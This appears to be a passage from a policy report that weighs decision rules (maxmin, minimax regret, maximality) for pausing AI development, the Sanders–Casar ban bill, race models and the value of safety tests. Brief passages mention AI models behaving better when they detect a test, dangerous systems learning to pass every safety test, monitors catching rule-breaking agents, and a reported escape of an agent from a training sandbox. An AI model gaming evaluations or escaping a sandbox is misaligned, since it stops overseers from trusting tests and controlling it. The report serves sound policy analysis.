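The bill also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say today's models can automate research. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, but on this reading it would outlaw the leading companies' current models. Losing those would be a far greater sacrifice than halting future ones, so officials can't be sure what they would be giving up either.

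Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, so a new version may do better. Casar wants the next Congress to prioritize a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. Sanders was still calling for both the pause and the ban in a Senate speech in early December.

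### Why a pause might lower the risk or raise it

In that speech, as Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, Sanders granted that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". Some AI company employees support the bill for similar reasons. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. These are arguments that p is high, and they support a pause only if pausing is safer.

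The usual argument for a pause is that it would provide more time. In DiGiovanni's version, as summarised in the reply *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, safety research could catch up with the technology, and lawmakers and the public could prepare. The value of that time depends partly on whether researchers can learn to control advanced systems without newer ones to study.

DiGiovanni also gives reasons to doubt that a pause would help. Reckless developers may ignore it. That could make the pause useless, but it wouldn't by itself make the world more dangerous than having no pause. Unreleased work may also pile up and come out all at once when the pause ends, leaving less time to deal with each advance. This is a stronger objection to a pause on releases than to the Sanders–Casar bill, which would forbid companies to develop, possess or use the banned systems even internally, though better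 chips and new ideas would still accumulate under the bill.

The most common objection in Washington is that a pause would help less careful developers, especially abroad. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage, and notes that the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence with investments of more than $53 billion. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country would guarantee that the country fell behind. The Sanders-Casar bill would tell the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would take effect whether or not they were reached.

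Some invented figures show how a pause could backfire. Suppose careful developers have an 80% chance of building superintelligence first and would then cause a catastrophe with probability 2%. Their less careful rivals have a 20% chance of being first and would then cause one with probability 5%. The total risk is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 5%, or 2.6%. Now suppose that a pause halves the careful developers' risk to 1% but cuts their chance of being first to 30%. The total rises to 3.8%. If the pause cut their chance only to 70%, the total would fall to 2.2%. With these figures, the pause reduces the risk as long as the careful developers' chance of being first stays above 60%.

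The effect of a pause therefore depends largely on how long it lasts compared with the lead of those who observe it. President Trump, who opposes international control of AI, said in September that the United States leads China "by a lot". If he is right, a short American pause might give up little, but a permanent one would eventually use up any lead unless other countries joined it. Marcus prefers wording by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that would let companies build more powerful systems once they had shown an independent authority that they could control them. This would also give companies a reason to do the safety research that a pause is supposed to make time for.

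### The running example with an uncertain pause

Let k be the ratio of the risk under a pause to the original risk, so that the pause scores −1000kp. So far k has been 0.1, but suppose it could be anything from 0.1, if the pause works well, to 1.5, if careless developers take the lead.

| Policy | Lowest score, narrow interval | Lowest score, wide interval |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | −20 | −240 |
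| Safeguards | −7 | −117 |
| Pause, k = 0.1 | −3 | −25 |
| Pause, k from 0.1 to 1.5 | −45 | −375 |

A government that follows maxmin now chooses safeguards on both intervals, where it used to pause. It would switch even if the pause could not backfire, as long as the pause might leave more than about 23% of the risk in place on the narrow interval, or about 47% on the wide one. The narrow threshold is about 23% because 1000 × 0.23 × 3% is about 7, the most that safeguards can lose.

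Higher estimates of the danger can now give this government a stronger reason not to pause. Raising the top of the interval for p from 3% to 25% strengthened the case for pausing when k was 0.1. Now that k might be 1.5, the same change moves the pause's lowest score from 38 points below that of safeguards to 258 points below.

On the wide interval, minimax regret also stops favouring the pause, but only once the pause might leave more than about 84% of the risk. Maximality and E-admissibility still permit all three policies on both intervals, because the pause is still best if p is 3% and k is 0.1.

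Rules with weights are less sensitive to the mere possibility of failure. Suppose officials know that p is 3% and think k is either 0.1 or 1.5. The table shows how much weight they must give to 1.5 before they prefer safeguards to a pause. The smooth rule uses the same function as before, φ(v) = −e^(−av), where a is the strength of ambiguity aversion.

| Rule | Weight on k = 1.5 needed to reject the pause |
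|---|---|
| Expected value | 9.5% |
| Smooth rule, a = 0.01 | 7.8% |
| Smooth rule, a = 0.1 | 0.75% |
| Maxmin | None, if the credal set allows k = 1.5 |

A government with weak ambiguity aversion behaves almost as it would if it maximized expected value. If its aversion is strong, a suspicion of less than 1% is enough to stop the pause.

DiGiovanni's illustrative credence that a pause would lower the risk is 0.45 to 0.65. If a pause that lowers the risk leaves a tenth of it and any other pause multiplies it by 1.5, the average value of k is between 0.59 and 0.87. Safeguards leave only half the risk and keep most of the benefit, so they beat the pause at every value of p. Even maximality would then rule out the pause, even though a pause might be more likely to help than to harm. Officials therefore need some idea of how much a pause would change the risk, as well as in which direction.

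### Safety spending that might achieve nothing

The example has so far assumed that the effect of safeguards is known. If safeguards might leave more than about 93% of the risk in place, their lowest score on the narrow interval falls below −20. A government that follows maxmin would then continue without restrictions if its only other option were the uncertain pause.

Safety spending has the same problem in a purer form. Suppose a research programme costs 0.01 points and would remove somewhere between none and half of the risk under continue. On the narrow interval, the lowest score is −20 without the programme and −20.01 with it, because in the worst case the danger is at its highest, the research achieves nothing and the government has still paid for it. A government that follows maxmin refuses the programme. It would refuse at any price above zero, and however high p might be. (This is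 also why the maxmin budget in Jones's model can fall to zero.)

This counts against a rule that people recommend for its caution. A government following it would give up all 10 points of benefit for a pause of known effectiveness, but wouldn't risk a hundredth of a point on research that might halve the danger. By the same reasoning, a homeowner would refuse a five-dollar fire extinguisher because every extinguisher of that make might be faulty.

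Defenders of maxmin have a partial answer. The rule uses expected values, so the government refuses only if some probability function in its credal set gives the programme no chance at all of helping. If every member of the set gives the programme at least a 1% chance of halving the risk, its lowest expected benefit is 0.15 points at a p of 3%, and the government pays. The programme is worth its cost even if officials are sure only that it will remove at least a three-thousandth of the risk on average. But they could hardly have evidence that distinguishes a three-thousandth from zero, and the decision depends on that distinction. Some safety research might also help companies build more powerful systems sooner, in which case its lowest expected benefit would be negative.

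A government can sometimes avoid the problem by funding several programmes together. Buchak's reasoning about charities whose methods rest on opposing theories applies here. Suppose two programmes cost 0.5 points each, exactly one of their theories is right, and the programme based on the right theory will remove a fifth of the risk. Under maxmin, the government rejects each programme on its own but funds the pair, because together they save 6 points if p is 3%, whichever theory is right.

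Other rules support some spending even on a single uncertain programme. Under the α-maxmin rule, the government buys the programme that costs 0.01 points unless α, the weight on the worst case, is above 0.98. Under the smooth rule, spending depends on how likely officials think the programme is to succeed. Suppose p is 3%, and they give 10% weight to the programme halving the risk and 90% to its doing nothing. A government that maximises expected value would pay up to 1.5 points for it, while one with strong ambiguity aversion (a = 0.1) would pay about 0.8. Paying less seems a much more reasonable form of caution than refusing to pay anything, but the smooth rule requires weights that a credal set leaves out.

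### Total outcomes and the difference a policy makes

All these calculations judge a policy by how the world turns out under it. Officials could instead judge it by the difference it makes compared with what would otherwise have happened. This doesn't change which policy has the highest expected value, because it subtracts the same amount from each. But it can reverse the choice under maxmin, even if the effects of every policy are known.

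The earlier example of a pause that leaves exactly a tenth of the risk shows this. The table compares each policy with three possible baselines on the narrow interval.

| Baseline | Continue | Safeguards | Pause | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | −1.5 to 13 | −9.1 to 17 | Continue |
| Safeguards | −13 to 1.5 | 0 | −7.6 to 4 | Safeguards |
| Pause | −17 to 9.1 | −4 to 7.6 | 0 | Pause |

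Maxmin over total outcomes favours the pause, since its lowest score is only −3. But the pause could turn out 9.1 points worse than continuing, so maxmin over differences from continuing favours continuing, whose difference is zero by definition. A government that applies maxmin to differences from any baseline will stick to that baseline unless some other policy is better at every value of p in the interval.

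Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2024), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that being cautious about the difference one makes can conflict with wanting the world to be better. They show that such caution can violate stochastic dominance, a principle that forbids choosing an option if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. For example, suppose the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and an official can change these values to 1 and 11. Acting would replace an even chance of 10 or 0 with an even chance of 11 or 1, which is an improvement. But it would also make the world worse by 9 if the coin lands heads and better by 11 if it lands tails, so an official who dislikes risking harm may refuse.

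Greaves and colleagues also find that people with this attitude can defeat their shared aims. Suppose 100 funders of safety research each choose between a project sure to do 1 unit of good and one with a 50% chance of doing 3 units. If each picks the first project to be sure of making a difference, they will do 100 units of good in total. If they all picked the second and the projects succeeded or failed independently, the total would average 150 units and would almost certainly exceed 100.

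These results concern risk aversion. *Better difference-making views*, a forum post, argues that some of the objections also apply to ambiguity aversion, and that difference-making views favour the status quo when the default is to do nothing. It suggests several repairs. One is to rank each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them, which in the coin example means comparing 1 with 0 and 11 with 10. Another is to stop treating inaction as special, and perhaps to let every option serve as the baseline in turn. If a government in the running example uses every option as a baseline and judges each policy by its worst comparison, it gets −17 for continuing, −4 for safeguards and −9.1 for a pause. Each figure is the policy's largest regret with a minus sign, so the repaired rule is minimax regret, and it favours safeguards.

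Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the state must justify restrictions to the people they burden, which gives a government some reason to treat inaction, and so unrestricted development, as the baseline. But this principle is about who owes an explanation to whom. It doesn't imply that a death from an AI catastrophe the government failed to prevent matters less than a death caused by the government delaying a medicine. A private donor may reasonably want to know what their own money achieved, but a government is responsible for how its citizens' lives go overall.

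The baseline can also change. If Congress passed the Sanders–Casar bill, a pause would become the default, and lifting it would be the intervention. A government that applied maxmin to differences from the baseline would refuse to start the pause beforehand and refuse to end it afterwards, even if its beliefs and values stayed the same. Marcus's complaint that only another act of Congress could undo the permanent ban would be especially serious under such a government.

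### A race between two states

The effect of a pause depends heavily on whether other countries join it. Critics usually assume they won't, on the grounds that each country does better by racing, whatever the others do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that this is not always so. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

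In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing, and then one of them builds superintelligence. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both states equally. If the winner paused, there is none. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs each state C. A state's expected value is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [t(1 − W) − (1 − t)C]

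where s is the probability that its own system would be safe and t is the same probability for its rival's. Each is 0.85 for a state that races and 1 for a state that pauses.

If both states make the same choice, the leading state wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ measures how much chance affects the result. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). The table gives the results for two equally advanced states when the winner takes everything (W = 1).

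| σ | Chance of winning by racing while the rival pauses | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | A state pauses even if its rival races if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 0.8 | 2.2 |

When C is below the lower threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so, but a race is also stable. Above the higher threshold, both pause even without trust. If one state is well ahead, the leader may also pause while the other races to catch up.

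Greater uncertainty makes a mutual pause easier to sustain because racing achieves less. When σ is 0.1, a state that breaks the pause raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. When σ is 0.2, its chance of winning is only 68%, and if it wins, it still runs a 15% risk of catastrophe.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the states always builds it, and σ only affects which one. If the model included a case where superintelligence is impossible, racing and pausing would lead to the same result there, so the probability of that case would not affect the choice between them. The model therefore supports a claim about unpredictable races better than one about whether superintelligence is feasible.

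The uncertainty is also precise, because σ and the 15% are single known numbers and each state maximises expected value. Suppose instead that two equal states both follow maxmin and know only that σ is between 0.1 and 0.2. If a state expects its rival to pause, pausing has a known value of 0.5 and the value of racing is ambiguous, so the state pauses once C is above 0.8. If it expects its rival to race, the value of racing is known and the value of pausing alone is ambiguous, so it pauses only if C is above 8.9. Ambiguity aversion would strengthen an existing agreement to pause but make it harder for either state to pause first.

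The model leaves out ambiguity about what a pause does. A mutual pause removes all the danger, and each state gives up only the extra chance of winning that racing might have brought. The pause in the running example, by contrast, gives up the whole benefit of AI. If one of two equal states pauses alone when σ is 0.1, 82% of the risk of a mutual race remains, well above the 23% and 47% at which maxmin switches from a pause to safeguards. If the state that pauses is far enough ahead to win 88% of mutual races, 38% remains. Pausing alone can never raise the risk in this model because the two states are equally careless when they race, so the model can't be used to test the worry about less careful developers.

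The paper also acknowledges that real states can revise their choices, that more than two countries may take part, and that a government might slow down and improve safety without stopping. It expects additional countries to make a stable pause less likely. It cites open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024 as evidence that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. But a mutual pause also depends on how much leaders think they would lose by coming second. Trump said in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", which suggests a W close to 1. With σ at 0.1, lowering W to 0.7 would cut the lower threshold for equal states from 1.6 to 0.8, about as much as doubling σ would.

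## Waiting, testing and learning under imprecise credences

Many people who support a pause or a slow rollout of AI argue that we can expect to know more by the end of it. This argument is sound for a government with a precise credence, and a theorem supports it, but the theorem fails for imprecise credences. New evidence can leave a government less sure, and a government that follows maxmin might pay to avoid a test.

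### What free evidence is worth

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that people who maximise expected value never lower their expected value by looking at free evidence before they choose. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, explain why. Someone who chooses without the evidence gets the option with the best average score. Someone who looks first can pick the best option for each possible finding, and the average of those best scores is at least as high:

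average of (best score given each finding) ≥ best of (average score of each option)

The evidence has a positive value whenever it might change the choice.

Suppose an official gives a credence of one half to each of two values of p, 0.1% and 3%. If the official has to choose now, they will adopt safeguards, with an expected score of 0.25. If a study first revealed the right value, the official could continue if p is 0.1%, for a score of 9, and pause if it is 3%, for a score of −3. The expected score would then be 3, so the study is worth up to 2.75 points.

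Waiting for the study is worthwhile if the government can't undo its choice and the delay loses less than 2.75 points. If the government could switch policies later without loss, it could adopt safeguards now and reconsider when the results came out. The value of waiting therefore depends on irreversible harm, such as extinction, as well as on evidence.

The value of a study depends heavily on which rule for imprecise credences a government follows. On the narrow interval, a government following maxmin would pause, and its lowest score would be −3. Learning p first wouldn't raise that lowest score, because p might turn out to be 3%. The government would therefore give up no points for the study, though it would accept one that required no sacrifice, even though the result might let it end the pause. Under minimax regret, the study is worth up to 4 points, because safeguards might score 4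 points less than the best policy, and a government that knew p would always choose the best policy.

### Adopting a dangerous technology slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) works out how fast society should adopt a technology like generative AI if people can learn about its dangers over time. In the model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster, and the harm grows with the technology's abilities. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at an average rate of λ per year, and some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back.

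Each quiet year is good news. If μ is the probability that a disaster lies ahead, its odds after t quiet years are the starting odds multiplied by e^(−λt). A sector should switch once

gain in output now > μ × λ × η × L

where η is the probability that the sector can't switch back, and L is the present value of what society would lose if the sector were stuck with the new technology after a disaster. As μ falls and the technology improves, more sectors switch, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

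Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption because a more capable technology does more damage, and because a short delay matters less when more of the benefit lies far in the future. Private firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

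This argument still holds when the starting credence is imprecise. The odds fall at the same rate for every member of the credal set, so a planner who follows maxmin acts like a precise planner who starts from the highest value of μ. If that value is 50%, it takes about 28 quiet years to fall to 20%, where Acemoglu and Lensman's planner starts.

Uncertainty about λ weakens the argument more. If λ is 0.05, as in the illustration, 40 quiet years lower μ from 20% to about 3%. If λ is 0.005, so that a disaster would take 200 years to arrive on average, they lower it only to 17%, although the danger in any one year is then smaller too. If only much more capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe, as many people worry, quiet years with today's systems provide little evidence about p.

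The model also assumes that society learns at the same speed however widely it uses the technology, so it would learn as much during a complete pause as during a slow rollout. If people learn mainly by using the technology, a complete pause could stop the learning meant to justify it. Acemoglu and Lensman leave this possibility, and risk aversion, to later research. Lashkari suggests adding this kind of learning to Jones's model of safety spending, so that the government would revise both its safety budget and its use of AI as it learned more.

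### A test that leaves officials less certain

Suppose officials have a credence of 0.5 that a new technique for controlling AI systems works. Deploying a system that relies on it scores 1 if the technique works and −0.8 if it doesn't, while not deploying scores 0. Without further evidence, deploying has an expected score of 0.1.

The officials can first run a test that gives the right answer with probability f, whether or not the technique works. They know only that f is between 0.1 and 0.9. If the technique passes, Bayes' rule gives

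P(works | pass) = 0.5f / (0.5f + 0.5(1 − f)) = f

If the technique fails the test, the officials' credence that it works is 1 − f. Either result therefore changes their credence from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. This is dilation, in which evidence widens a credal interval whatever the evidence turns out to be. This happens here because a pass means either that the technique works and the test is right, or that neither is true, and the officials can't tell which is more likely.

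Under maxmin, the officials deploy if there is no test. After either test result, the lowest expected score of deploying is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.62, so they refuse. Since they can foresee this, they expect 0 with the test and 0.1 without it, and would give up as much as 0.1 to avoid the test. Bradley and Steele give a similar example in which someone pays not to learn which of two urns a marble will come from.

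An official who is sure that f is 0.7 does not have this problem. This official deploys after a pass, with an expected score of 0.46, and refuses after a fail. Each result has a probability of one half, so the test raises the expected score from 0.1 to 0.23. A precise official whose credences about f average 0.5 learns nothing useful from the result, so the test leaves the expected score unchanged.

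Tests of AI systems can be hard to interpret because a model may behave better when it detects a test than it does in ordinary use, and officials may not know how often this happens.

Repeating the test makes the problem worse. If the errors are independent, three passes in a row widen the interval to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Using several kinds of test may not help much. *On the Value of Varied Evidence for Imprecise Probabilities* finds that varied evidence doesn't always reduce uncertainty more than similar evidence does.

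Checking the test itself is more useful. Officials could try it on techniques they already know to work or fail. If they found that f was between 0.6 and 0.8, they would deploy after a pass and refuse after a fail, even under maxmin. The lowest expected score of that plan is 0.14, so they would now give up as much as 0.04 in score to run the test they had wanted to avoid.

Less pessimistic rules avoid the original problem. Under the α-maxmin rule, officials deploy after either result if α is below about 0.57. They also deploy under minimax regret, because refusing could forgo 0.82 points while deploying could lose only 0.62. Maximality permits either choice. Bradley and Steele prove that the rule sometimes permits people to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires them to, and they count this in its favour.

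### Plans that officials later abandon

Before the test, the best plan under maxmin is to deploy regardless of the result. This plan has an expected score of 0.1 for every value of f. After the result, the officials abandon the plan, although neither result should have surprised them. The same could happen if a legislature promised to end a pause when a control technique passes a test. After a pass, officials who follow maxmin would extend the pause because the technique might still have only a 10% chance of working. Developers who expected this would have little reason to pay for the test.

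Elga's argument that credences should be precise also concerns a series of choices. In the earlier example, an official with an imprecise credence can refuse two bets that together guarantee a gain of $5. Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person would refuse both if they knew from the start that both would be offered. A defender of imprecise credences could add a rule against refusing the second bet after refusing the first. But the second bet has the same payoffs whatever the official did earlier, so it is hard to see why the earlier refusal should matter.

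This argument works better against maximality, which permits both refusals, than against maxmin. An official who follows maxmin and looks ahead will accept the first bet, knowing that accepting the second will then make sense and guarantee the $5. With the uncertain test, maximality does better because it allows officials to take the free evidence, while maxmin makes them avoid it. An official with a precise credence avoids both problems.

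One reply is that officials should choose a plan at the start and carry it out. People who are certain to do this never need to avoid free evidence, because ignoring the evidence is one of the plans they can choose. But in the test example, the best plan under maxmin is to ignore the result, so commitment makes the test harmless but not useful. Officials would also have to deploy a system when some of their credences gave deployment an expected score of −0.62. And a legislature usually can't bind its successors.

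Another reply is to update credences differently. The usual method applies Bayes' rule to each probability function in the set. Alternatives include the geometric rule and a version of Dempster's rule, which this report described earlier as a way to combine experts' judgments. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that one of these two rules can widen an interval on the same evidence that leads the other to narrow it. In the test example, both give the same range as the usual method, 0.1 to 0.9, because a pass has a probability of one half whatever f is. For the same reason, officials can't prevent dilation by dropping the probability functions that predicted the result badly. Bradley and Steele think that changing the updating rule is unpromising and that dilation isn't a good reason to do it.

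### Intervals that never narrow

A very wide credal set may not narrow at all, however much evidence arrives. Philosophers call this inertia. Suppose officials want to know how often a monitoring system catches AI agents that break their instructions. Each member of their credal set starts with an estimate m, which counts for as much as s observations. After n trials in which the monitor catches k agents, that member's estimate is

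(s × m + k)/(s + n)

If m can be anything from 0 to 1 and s is 2, the interval is about 2 percentage points wide after 100 trials. If s is 1,000, it is still about 91 points wide. If the set has no upper limit on s, the interval stays at 0 to 1 no matter how many trials are run. Officials could end up with such a set because they wanted to avoid ruling anything out.

Radzvilas and colleagues ran simulations to test whether imprecise credences lead to worse decisions in less extreme cases. Computer players bet repeatedly on a coin of unknown bias, seeing four new tosses before each bet. A randomly chosen number δ set the stakes. A bet on heads won 1 − δ or lost δ, and a bet on tails won δ or lost 1 − δ. Players could also abstain. For a player with credence h in heads, betting on heads has an expected payoff of h − δ, and betting on tails has an expected payoff of δ − h. A precise player therefore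 expects to profit from one of the bets unless h equals δ, while a cautious player whose credal interval includes δ may abstain.

Each test had 1,000 games, with coins that landed heads 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. One player began with a precise credence that treated every bias as equally likely. The others began with sets of credences and used nine different decision rules. The precise player earned significantly more on average. Some of the others did as well with certain coins, but none did better. The precise player was also the best at avoiding an overall loss, which is surprising because people often recommend imprecise credences for their caution. The imprecise players were slower to act on the useful information in small samples, and those who often abstained had fewer winnings to cover their losses.

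Radzvilas and colleagues conclude that there is an "ambiguity dilemma", in which a narrower set of probabilities leads to better decisions but represents less of the player's ignorance. They don't think this is a reason to give up imprecise credences altogether. For AI policy, the simulations are most relevant to decisions that regulators make often and can soon check, such as how far to trust a monitoring system. A decision about a pause is very different from 1,000 small bets on the same coin, because the loss from a mistake could be far larger than any gain and there might be no later decisions to make up for it.

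### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try a new technology within limits while a regulator watches. In Acemoglu and Lensman's version, sectors where a disaster would do little damage can adopt the technology freely, and the rest must wait until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind is better than no regulation.

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) compares the expected loss from wrongly blocking a technology with the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. If one loss is much larger than the other, the regulator should act at once to avoid it, but if they are closer, the regulator should wait and monitor. A sandbox makes waiting reasonable by limiting how long a trial lasts and how many people it affects. But if the available evidence can't distinguish safe technologies from dangerous ones, there is no reason to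 wait, and the regulator should avoid the larger loss. A sandbox is also less useful for a general-purpose AI system that might copy itself elsewhere, since the regulator can't be sure that the trial will stay small.

The regulator has precise probabilities in Kaivanto's model and in Acemoglu and Lensman's. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), the regulator has a precise credence that a technology is beneficial but doesn't know what its developer will discover while building it, or how quickly. The developer learns in private and wants to go further than the regulator does. The regulator looks for the rule with the best worst-case result over all the ways the developer's learning could go.

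The best rule is to charge a fixed fee, allow research up to a certain level without further taxes, and forbid anything beyond that level. Below the limit, the developer can stop if it discovers a danger, and whenever it wants to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. At the limit, the developer must stop even if its evidence is favorable. Under an ordinary tax, a long period without disasters could make the developer just confident enough to carry on when the regulator, given the same information, would prefer it to stop, and the resulting harm is unbounded in the worst case.

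Even this very cautious regulator bans research from the start only if its initial credence is pessimistic enough. In this model people learn only as the technology advances, so a complete ban would also stop them from learning. The regulator can raise the limit later, but only when its beliefs become more favourable. A government that can't assess AI systems itself would have no basis for raising the limit, which is a strong reason to train and hire experts before it needs them.

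### What evidence would end a pause

The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would last until a new department had written safety rules, so it could end without any new evidence about p. OpenAI's leaders prefer a condition that depends on evidence. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. According to OpenAI, an agent's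 escape from a training sandbox led the company to suspend work on its strongest models in September, both training and testing, and this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check the evidence, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair until somebody defines "sufficient". Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. This could determine when a company has to produce evidence, but not what the evidence must show.

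In another policy essay, OpenAI argues that it and others should let "confidence in safety" increasingly set the pace of progress. How much confidence is enough depends on the decision rule. Suppose a government with the wide interval has paused, and p is its credence that AI systems are dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose also that safe systems always pass a test, while dangerous ones pass half the time. Each independent pass then halves the odds of danger.

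| Rule | The government replaces the pause with safeguards when | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, starting from 12.55% | p is below 2% | 3 |
| Minimax regret | the top of the interval is below about 4.5% | 3 |
| Maxmin | the top of the interval is below 2% | 5 |
| Maximality | it likes, but it must do so once the top is below 2% | 0 to 5 |

(The threshold for minimax regret was 4.3% earlier. It is slightly higher here because each pass also lowers the bottom of the interval.)

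If everyone agrees how good the test is, maxmin requires only two more passes than expected value does. The rules differ much more when the test might be worthless. Suppose dangerous systems may have learned to pass every time, and let w be the credence that they have. After n passes, the odds of danger are the original odds multiplied by

w + (1 − w)/2ⁿ

This factor never falls below w, however many passes there are. A precise official who starts at 12.55% can therefore end the pause only if w is below about 14%. The threshold is also about 14% under minimax regret and about 6% under maxmin, but under these rules w must be below the threshold in every member of the credal set. If even one member assigns probability 1 to the test being worthless, a government that follows either rule will never end the pause because of passes alone. Officials could lower w by building systems with known hidden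 faults and checking how often the test catches them.

In that case, maximality always permits the government to end the pause but never requires it to. Whether the pause ends may then depend on how the law is worded. If the pause expires after two years unless the legislature renews it, officials can let it lapse. On the same evidence, they can leave it in place if the law continues it until developers prove that their systems are safe.
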